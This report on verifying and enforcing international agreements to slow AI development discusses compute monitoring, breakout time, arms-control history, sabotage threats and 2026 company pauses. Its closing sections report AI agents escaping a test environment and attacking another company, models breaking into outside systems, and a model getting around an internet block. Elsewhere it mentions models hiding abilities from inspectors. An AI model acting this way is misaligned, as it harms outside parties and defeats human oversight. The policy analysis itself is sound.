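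A developer could also declare how it trained a model, and inspectors could rerun randomly chosen pieces of the training to see whether they get the same results. Power meters would provide a separate estimate of how much computing took place. The reruns need computers that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, and a cheating developer might design code and data to pass them. The meters' margin of error could also hide a small breach.

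Scher and Thiergart also like a simpler method that restricts what chips can do instead of watching them. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve customers but would be of little use for a large training run. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

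How hard a slowdown is to check also depends on what rivals have agreed to. If they shut down whole data centres, inspectors need only confirm that the machines are off. If they stop training but keep serving customers, inspectors have to tell the two apart. Pacing is harder still, because inspectors must also judge whether each new model is within the agreed safety limits. They would need to be sure they were testing the developer's real model and that it wasn't hiding its abilities. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so some important properties may be impossible to check even if the equipment works perfectly.

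Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, also think verification is achievable but mostly not ready. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because Miles Brundage worked on both 2025 studies and Aaron Scher worked on two of the three. None of the three shows a complete system resisting a state trying to defeat it.

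Governments that wanted an agreement before the verification devices were finished would have to let foreign inspectors see more. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology.

### What insiders could reveal

A large secret project needs engineers, managers and technicians who know about it. Whistleblower programmes would give them a safe way to report a breach, and inspectors could interview them and look for inconsistencies. Intelligence agencies could also recruit sources or intercept messages without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but don't know how effective they would be.

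Somebody is much more likely to report a breach if the project is large. If each person who knows about the breach has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 people reports it within the year. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. These decisions aren't actually independent, because a government that threatens whistleblowers' families can silence everyone at once. Fewer people will also know about a breach if AI takes over more of the research.

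Baker and colleagues think a full system based on insiders could verify compliance by itself, at least in principle, but Harack and colleagues consider insider evidence too unreliable to use without technical checks. An intelligence agency may also be unable to show its evidence to a third country without exposing its source, which makes it harder to convince others of a breach.

### Better algorithms and a fixed ceiling

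Even with perfect monitoring, a ceiling on compute would become less effective as algorithms improved. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100 units of compute, so rivals ban any training run that large. If better algorithms cut the required amount by two-thirds each year, a dangerous model would take about 33 units after one year and fewer than four after three. A developer could then train one without exceeding the ceiling, and inspectors would correctly report that everyone was complying.

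Better chips make the problem worse, because a hidden cluster of a given size can do more. For both reasons, Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They think verification could instead let governments understand the newest models and prepare defences before the models' abilities spread. A ten-year slowdown would then need a plan for using that time.

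Rivals could lower the ceiling as algorithms improve, but it would then cover more computers, eventually including those at universities and small companies and powerful home machines. The methods in Baker and colleagues' study are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Checking smaller projects would require more intrusive inspections and more precise measurements.

The other possibility is to slow progress in algorithms. The example treaty in the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the size of training runs and restricts some AI research. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that favours an international halt. A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on compute, because a researcher may need only a notebook to develop a new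 idea. Testing the idea can still take a lot of chips, so monitors might be able to catch the largest experiments.

### Breakout time

Inspectors don't have to prevent every breach if they can detect breaches early enough. *Breakout time* is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. An agreement can work if inspectors can detect a breach and other parties can respond to it within the breakout time.

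In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two or three months, and the negotiators wanted at least a year. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also reduced its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored its sites, so that other governments would have months to react if Iran started to build a bomb.

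Inspections could show that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, but they couldn't keep the United States in it. The United States left in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran later exceeded them.

Advocates of an AI pause have suggested setting its limits in the same way. Suppose the best permitted model would need another 1.2 million chip-months of training to reach a forbidden capability, and a country could hide 50,000 chips. Its breakout time would be 24 months. If inspectors need six months to notice and governments need another six to respond, they have a year to spare. A new algorithm that cut the remaining training by two-thirds would reduce the breakout time to eight months, and the response would come too late. To restore the 24 months, the parties would have to reduce the number of chips anyone could hide to about 17,000,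 or lower the permitted level of capability, which could mean deleting models that companies have already built.

This approach has an advantage over a fixed ceiling because the parties can use it to work out when to tighten the rules and by how much. It also shows that a limit can be too high even if everything below it is harmless, because a developer just below the limit could cross it very quickly.

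Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium to the level used in power stations takes more than half of the work needed for a bomb, but physicists can calculate how long the rest would take with a given number of centrifuges. Nobody can reliably make a similar calculation for AI, partly because each model can help build the next. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the time a country would need to reach a given AI capability as an open research question. A cautious agreement might therefore aim for an estimated breakout time of three years, which would still leave one year if the estimate were three times too long.

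### When inspection reveals too much

Even if inspectors could check everything, governments might not let them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Inspections must show that a state is complying without revealing so much that rivals could more easily attack or outcompete it. For some weapons, any inspection thorough enough to show compliance would reveal too much.

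Suppose a state will slow down only if inspectors would catch at least 60% of its rival's breaches. The rival fears for its secrets and will allow only enough access to catch 40%. Even if both want the agreement, they can't reach it unless someone finds a way to catch more breaches with the same access.

Iraq's disputes with weapons inspectors in the 1990s are one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Inspectors looking for banned weapons could also learn where Saddam Hussein's security forces operated, which would have helped anyone who wanted to overthrow him. So Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspections even where it had nothing banned to hide, and other governments couldn't easily tell that kind of obstruction from cheating.

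AI inspections could reveal sensitive information. The locations of data centres might help an enemy choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Baker and colleagues consider a developer's code and model weights much more sensitive. An inspector who copied the weights would have the whole model without having to build it, unlike one who looked at a missile. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI for secret work, and they may share data centres with ordinary customers.

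Harack and colleagues call this trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements and propose a way to reduce it. Equipment in a developer's data centre would calculate a short code, known as a *cryptographic commitment*, from each piece of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different code. The developer would later load the data into a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. Computers there would check that the data matched the codes and run the other side's tests. Only the results, perhaps just a pass or a fail, would leave the building.

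In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this could let inspectors catch more breaches without seeing more secrets. A similar change in 1987 helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Inspectors stayed at the gates of one missile factory in each country and examined what came out, so they didn't need to tour the inside. The AI version is harder to trust, because both sides would have to believe that the equipment recorded everything. The neutral data centre would also hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world, so spies would have a strong reason to break into it.

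Rivals could also agree without any verification. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments became suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they didn't get a detailed account from inside until a senior scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect. A frightened or loyal workforce can therefore keep a secret for more than twice the longest finite lag in the table above.

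Later negotiators tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

The United States could accept a biological weapons treaty without inspections partly because it didn't think it was giving up much. President Richard Nixon had already renounced them in 1969, when the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expects AGI to decide the balance of power would give up far more if it slowed down while its rival cheated.

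## What could make breaking an agreement a losing move?

Inspectors can report a breach, but they can't make anyone regret it. A state that cares only about its own payoff will keep an agreement if

*G* < *p* × *F*,

where *G* is what it expects to gain from a breach, *p* is the chance that others detect the breach and *F* is the penalty they then impose.

The earlier deal left the frontrunner with a 70% chance of winning. On a scale where a safe win is worth 100, the laggard got 30 by complying and about 33 by secretly racing, a gain of 3.2 before rounding. If inspectors would catch 30% of breaches, the penalty must exceed 3.2/0.3, or about 11, to deter cheating.

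A penalty of that size looks feasible, but the laggard's expected gain from cheating depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of its AI if it races and wins. The example assumed this chance was 15%. A laggard that put it at 5% would expect to gain 12.7 by cheating, so the penalty would have to be above 42.

False alarms also weaken the threat of punishment. Suppose inspectors accuse an honest state 10% of the time. Cheating then raises the chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, so the penalty in the first example has to rise from 11 to 16 to deter cheating. An honest state would also expect to lose 1.6 to mistaken punishment, which makes it less willing to sign.

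The penalty also has to arrive within the breakout time, because a cheat that reached AGI first might be too powerful to punish.

### The threat of sabotage

One way to meet that deadline is to sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that fear of this can stop states from trying. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. They think the great powers are already roughly in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

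Sabotage works mainly by reducing *G* in the condition above. It needs no treaty, and it slows both sides. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state in an ordinary race tries to slow only its rival, but under mutual deterrence it must also hold back its own project.

Barnett and Scher think states may end up threatening sabotage by default. They say the situation is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it. Each side must also know that its rival can do both, or it won't be deterred.

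A state could act against a rival because it fears that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage or will lose control of its AI. It might begin with cyberattacks or *model poisoning*, which means tampering with a model so that it doesn't work properly. If that failed, it could destroy data centres or the factories that supply their chips, though *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attacks as a last resort.

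Barnett and Scher give three precedents for sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. These show that governments sabotage dangerous projects. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. None shows how a nuclear superpower would react if another one attacked its data centres.

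The trigger is also much less clear under MAIM than in nuclear deterrence, because a state has to respond to a rival's progress rather than to an attack. Suppose a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, and bombing the rival's data centres would prevent it but carry a 10% chance of a war that does 500. The attack is worthwhile only if the state thinks the project has more than a 50% chance of succeeding. The rival can't see the state's estimate, so it could provoke an attack by accident or pass the 50% mark without being attacked.

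A supporter of MAIM could reply that uncertainty helps, because a state that doesn't know where the line is will stay well away from it. That is plausible for a cautious government, but one that thinks it is about to lose the race anyway has less reason to be cautious.

*Against racing to AGI* raises another problem. AI may improve surveillance, which would make it harder to get a saboteur into a project, and developers may learn to resist cyberattacks. If both happen, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and a state that spotted a dangerous project would have to either ignore it or risk a war. Rivals could try to avoid this by agreeing to leave their data centres open to attack, but each would have to trust the other not to attack for reasons other than stopping a dangerous project.

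Sabotage also leaves knowledge intact. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the developer may have copies of the model weights elsewhere, and its researchers still know how they trained the model. An attack therefore only delays the developer, and perhaps not for long if it has spare chips.

### Two designs for an agreement

An agreement could set the trigger in advance and try milder penalties first. The most detailed proposals are the MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft treaty (November 2025) and Plan A, the course recommended in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. Both rest on a deal between the United States and China and aim to delay superintelligence. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal and would arrive in 2030 without it.

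| | MIRI Technical Governance Team | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Caps training runs at a level below many 2025 models | Lets compute grow in declared and monitored data centres |
| Algorithms | Bans research that advances towards superintelligence | Slows progress and makes research public |
| Members | United States and China in charge, nearly all countries as members | A joint American and Chinese regime, with others catching up |
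| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Each side can destroy the other's compute |
| End | No fixed end, and a member that leaves gives up its chips | Superintelligence in 2040, after years of safety research |

The MIRI draft measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so training it again would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility. The largest group allowed outside one, running constantly at full speed, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

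*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, apparently by one of the plan's writers, takes a different view of compute, arguing that more of it is good if rivals are coordinating, as long as they prepare in advance for the deal to collapse. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI grows quickly in the early 2030s, and developers pause in the middle of the decade to work on safety, when models are as capable as human geniuses. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the plan's "Total Research Transparency" requires companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

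The plan relies heavily on knowing where the chips are. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan seeks to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute. Even 1% of the 2026 stock would be about 171,000 H100-equivalents. If the world's compute grew a hundredfold, the missing 1% would be as large as the whole stock is now. The MIRI Technical Governance Team likewise argues that the danger comes from the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. This is a serious weakness in a plan that lets compute grow for years.

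The MIRI draft avoids this problem, but it depends on a research ban that is hard to check. The team estimates that about 5,000 people do technical work at the top AI companies, so governments could track many of them through interviews and employment records. The team admits that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

### Who decides that someone has cheated?

Under the MIRI draft, a state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation isn't good enough, an Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The Council can then demand that a violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

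At first, the Council's only members are the United States and China, and they have to agree on every decision, so neither could order an inspection of the other or declare it in breach without its consent. The procedure could work well against a third country, but in practice it exempts the two states whose rivalry matters most.

The draft gets round this by allowing any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The acting state should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council first, and it must say publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, though a government whose data centres have been attacked may not keep that promise. Between the two superpowers, the draft therefore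 depends on much the same threat as MAIM, with clearer rules about when to use it.

Under Plan A, AI hardware would be located and designed so that, if the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the other's chips and neither can use them to race. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes a breakdown as more dangerous than secret projects, which helps explain why the plan includes this threat. The threat works only if destroying the chips takes less time than winning with them. A reader commenting on a critique of the plan by Forethought, a research organisation, notes that nobody knows how quickly a state that broke the deal could gain a decisive advantage.

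The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lets each side see and destroy the other's compute but contains almost no procedures for making decisions. Such procedures matter because most disputes would be ambiguous. A data centre might go offline for repairs, or a company might call a forbidden training run a safety test. If governments can respond only by destroying billions of dollars' worth of chips, they will probably overlook small breaches, and a patient cheat could commit many of them.

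Friedman adds that both sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and whoever settles disputes. He says the scenario moves from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, although by the project's own assessment much of the technology doesn't exist yet. He also thinks the scenario neglects Taiwan and other third countries whose cooperation it needs. The MIRI draft suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without being a party, as it does now with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

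### Leaving the agreement

A state that can leave an agreement freely has no need to cheat. Under the MIRI draft, a member can withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, the same wording that many arms treaties use. Unlike those treaties, the draft requires the departing state to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. Other members can attack it after it leaves if it tries to build superintelligence.

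In theory, this heavily penalises leaving, but it depends on a government continuing to cooperate after it has decided to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, and sanctions didn't make it give up the programme. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests stronger measures. For example, American and Chinese officials could each have a switch that permanently disables the other country's chips, or rivals could put their data centres in third countries that would seize them if either side left. A state that fears a surprise attack may refuse such a switch.

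An agreement also has to specify when it ends. The MIRI draft has no expiry date and might last for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) instead recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

Governments can accept a fixed period more easily because they know what they are giving up. But as the end approaches, a government that cheats has less future cooperation to lose, so it has less reason to comply. Finke's proposal partly avoids this problem because the period ends with new conditions rather than a return to racing, but members would have to believe that the new organisation could enforce those conditions.

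### Withholding chips and sharing benefits

Cutting off a cheat's chip supply is less likely to start a war than bombing its data centres, and governments can reverse it if the accusation turns out to be wrong. A handful of governments could impose the penalty, because few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

Cutting off a country's chip supply for breaking the agreement weakens it slowly, because it keeps the chips it already has. Suppose the country holds 10% of the world's AI compute and can't get any more. If the world total grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, the country's share falls to about 3% after one year and below 1% after two. The cutoff is therefore a heavy penalty for a breach that takes three years to succeed, but almost no penalty for one that takes six months.

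The penalty is also one-sided. The United States and its allies could withhold chips from China, but China would have to withhold something else, such as the minerals that chip-makers need. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has suggested, among other options, having makers build a lock into every new chip, so that the chip stops working unless several countries regularly approve its use. This penalty would be faster and more even, but both sides would first have to trust the lock.

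A rival that cheats could also lose the benefits shared with it. In the first example, losing chips or AI model access worth 11 would deter the laggard as much as a fine of 11. The MIRI draft offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a more generous approach, Plan A, which lets many companies and countries get close to the frontier.

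Rewards demand more of members than threats do, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, while a reward has to be provided for as long as the agreement lasts. To deter cheating, a reward also has to be something members can take back. They can stop supplying chips or switch off access to a model, but they can't withdraw an algorithm once it has been published. Plan A's open research may therefore persuade more countries to join, but it does little to stop them from cheating afterward.

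### Waiting for enough members

A state may refuse to sign because it fears being the only one to slow down. A *minimum-membership clause* removes that fear, because the agreement binds nobody until enough states have joined.

In the stag hunt described earlier, where disaster means a loss of 200, a rival gets −32 if it slows down alone and −25 if both race, so signing an unconditional promise is risky. With a minimum-membership clause, a rival that signs can keep racing until the other signs too. Signing therefore leaves it no worse off, since it still gets −25 if the other refuses and gets 37.5 if the other joins and both comply.

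Even with the clause, states would still be tempted to cheat once the agreement is in force. In a prisoner's dilemma, both might sign and then race in secret, so the agreement would need penalties.

Drafters also have to decide how many countries must join before the agreement takes effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption. A similar rule based on compute would work badly. The United States holds about 72% of the world's AI compute, so it could meet a two-thirds requirement alone. China holds about 10%, so other countries could meet any requirement up to about 90% without it.

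Naming the countries that must join before the treaty takes effect would be simpler, but it would give each of them a veto. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries, and it took effect in 1970, two years after it opened for signature. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty on AI, borrows some of its principles from the NPT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries and still isn't in force because several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. A treaty that named only the two leading AI powers would have fewer vetoes to overcome, but it would let them start before the next-largest developers had joined. The MIRI Technical Governance Team estimates that without global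 enforcement, such a pact might hold for only a couple of years before another country caught up.

### When penalties do more harm than good

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues have studied whether punishing unsafe development is always worthwhile. Their model of a race, introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019), uses *evolutionary game theory*. Players in such a model copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best reply, so successful habits spread through the population.

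Teams compete in pairs over many rounds, dividing a benefit, *b*, each round in proportion to their speed. A careful team moves at speed 1 and gives up *c* per round to take precautions. A careless team skips them and moves at speed *s*, which is greater than 1. When a careful team meets a careless one, the careful team gets *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* per round and the careless team gets *sb*/(*s* + 1). Whichever team finishes first also gets a large prize, but a careless team may have a disaster and lose everything.

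Suppose a careless team is 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, and the race is so short that only the final prize matters. If payoffs are measured per unit of time and the prize is worth 100 at the careful pace, two careful teams get 50 each. If there is no disaster, two careless teams get 75 each because they finish sooner, and a careless team racing a careful one gets 150 while the careful team gets nothing.

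| Chance of disaster for a careless team | Each of two careful teams gets | Each of two careless teams gets | Habit that spreads | Effect of making everyone careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | carelessness | each loses 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | carelessness | each gains 12.5 |
| 85% | 50 | 11.25 | care | no change |

Regulation helps only when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, even two careless teams do better than two careful ones. Above 78%, carelessness is so risky that teams give it up without regulation. The upper limit comes from comparing the average payoffs of a team that meets careful and careless rivals equally often. A careful team averages 25, and a careless one averages 112.5 times its chance of avoiding disaster. These are equal when the chance of disaster is about 78%. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a review of the field, describes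 the same three regions, with regulation needed only in the middle one.

A regulator may not know which region it is in. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing every careless team reduces dangerous behaviour in the middle region but also suppresses useful innovation where the risk is low. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) compares punishment with rewards for careful teams and finds that rewards can make development safer and faster in some cases, without the same danger of over-regulation.

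*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) suggests another solution, in which teams choose whether to promise to be careful and only those that break the promise are punished. In the model, this greatly reduces carelessness in the middle region without restricting innovation where the risk is low.

These results fit ordinary AI products better than AGI, because a disaster in the model harms only the careless team. If either team's disaster would ruin both, and the two risks were independent, two careless teams with a 20% risk each would both survive only 64% of the time. Each would get 48 on average, less than the 50 it would get if both were careful. Regulation would then be worthwhile even at a risk that is acceptable in the original model. Voluntary promises would also be too weak, since one state that made no promise could endanger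 everyone. That is why the MIRI draft also allows action against non-members.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Great powers have accepted limits on their most important weapons before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new battleships. In February 1922, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It took effect in August 1923, once all five had ratified it.

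The treaty limited the total tonnage of each country's *capital ships* (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the members also stopped building capital ships for ten years, and they scrapped dozens of existing or unfinished ones.

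Japan had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%. It accepted the lower figure after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made a smaller Japanese fleet more secure near home. The Americans were also secretly reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams during the talks, so they knew it would settle for 60%.

The treaty did slow the competition in battleships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the halt in construction for the United States, Britain and Japan until the end of 1936. Neither treaty had inspectors or a list of penalties. But a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that was hard to hide, so if one country had started building extra ones, the others could have built more too. Cheating on a ship's size was easier. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were well over their official 10,000 tons.

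The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a country could have. Competition shifted to cruisers, and navies built large numbers of them as close to the maximum size as they could. The United States, Britain and Japan failed to agree on a limit on numbers at a conference in Geneva in 1927, and France and Italy refused to take part. The London treaty limited the three largest navies' cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1930. An AI agreement that limited only compute could similarly shift competition to algorithms.

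The fixed ratio also became a grievance. The Fleet Faction, a group of Japanese officers led by Admiral Katō Kanji, wanted a navy equal to those of Britain and the United States. The group gained influence during the 1930s, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. Under the treaty, one member's notice ended it for everyone, so the limits expired at the end of 1936. A year later, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

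Japan's only penalty for leaving the Washington Naval Treaty was that its rivals were also free to build more warships. That turned out to be severe, because American industry was so much larger. In 1940, Congress approved a 70% expansion of the US Navy, which Japan had no hope of matching. Katō Tomosaburō, the admiral who negotiated for Japan in 1922, had accepted the treaty's ratio partly because he thought his country couldn't win a building race against the United States. By 1934, the officers who shared his view had lost the argument at home.

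## Can companies slow down without their governments?

Several companies postponed training runs in 2026. A company can do this the day it decides to, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty took effect 18 months after five governments signed it. How much a pause slows the race depends on how competitors respond. A company can pause alone, offer to pause if its competitors do, or agree with them to pause together, and each option gives competitors different reasons to slow down or race.

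### What a pause does to a competitor

A company that pauses alone is betting that its competitor fears a disaster enough to do the same. In the invented game, the competitor also pauses if it would lose 200 in a disaster, but keeps racing if it would lose only 100.

Offering to pause if the competitor does is safer. If each company can see what the other is doing and respond quickly, the competitor can't race alone for long. It must choose between both companies slowing down and both racing, so it should accept even if it would lose only 100 in a disaster. But two companies that make the same offer may both keep racing while each waits for the other, and if the offer requires every competitor to join, one refusal cancels it. The company also gives up nothing until the others accept, so the offer reveals little about what it would do.

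Under a joint agreement, all the companies start slowing down on the same day, so none has to wait for the others to go first. But a company might still gain by secretly racing, so the agreement needs checks and penalties, as a treaty would. The agreement may also be illegal.

### From a promise to an offer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, whether or not others paused. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

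This fits the pacing model, in which a firm level with a racing rival gains no safety by stopping. However, developers are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the new policy drops the promise when it would have mattered most. By June, Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

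In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Employees can't commit their employers to slowing down, but the signatures were some evidence that people at rival companies also wanted to. Such evidence matters in a stag hunt, where companies may race only because they doubt that the others will slow down.

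### Who stopped, and for how long?

| Stop in 2026 | Reason | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Security and alignment concerns after its agents attacked another company | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Security and alignment concerns after its models broke into outside systems | Outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
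| OpenAI, September | A model got around a block on internet access | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | Open-ended when reported |
| Anthropic, November | A wish for better security and alignment, with no incident | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

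The August stops came after about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026) that OpenAI was slowing both development and release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Anthropic described its own stop in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

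OpenAI's September pause in frontier AI training ended on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says it lasted 11 days. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

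These four stops were for repairs. A developer whose agents break into other companies faces lawsuits and angry customers, and may lose its secrets, so it has good reason to stop even if it wants to win the race. Competitors had no reason to match the stops, and OpenAI didn't make its return to training depend on what they did.

Anthropic's November delay comes closest to the kind of restraint that others might copy. Amodei said no incident had caused it and that he hoped Anthropic's steps would be useful to others. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to security, monitoring and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. But smaller-scale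 research continued, which will make up for some of the delay. Much of the work also protects Anthropic itself, for example by training sensitive models on isolated computers to prevent theft.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That is fair, since if Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be risking about half of it.

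There is no public sign that any rival slowed its training in response to these stops. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. Anthropic told investors about its own delay on 26 October. Google had begun releasing its Gemini 4 models earlier that month and released the fourth on 18 November. These releases are weak evidence about training, since a company can sell a finished model while postponing the next one. An earlier delay is better evidence of what a company can lose by waiting. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

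### Asking everyone to slow down

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. The next day, Amodei (2026) made a public proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, known as *recursive self-improvement*, and that he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

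Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three parts:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
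- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

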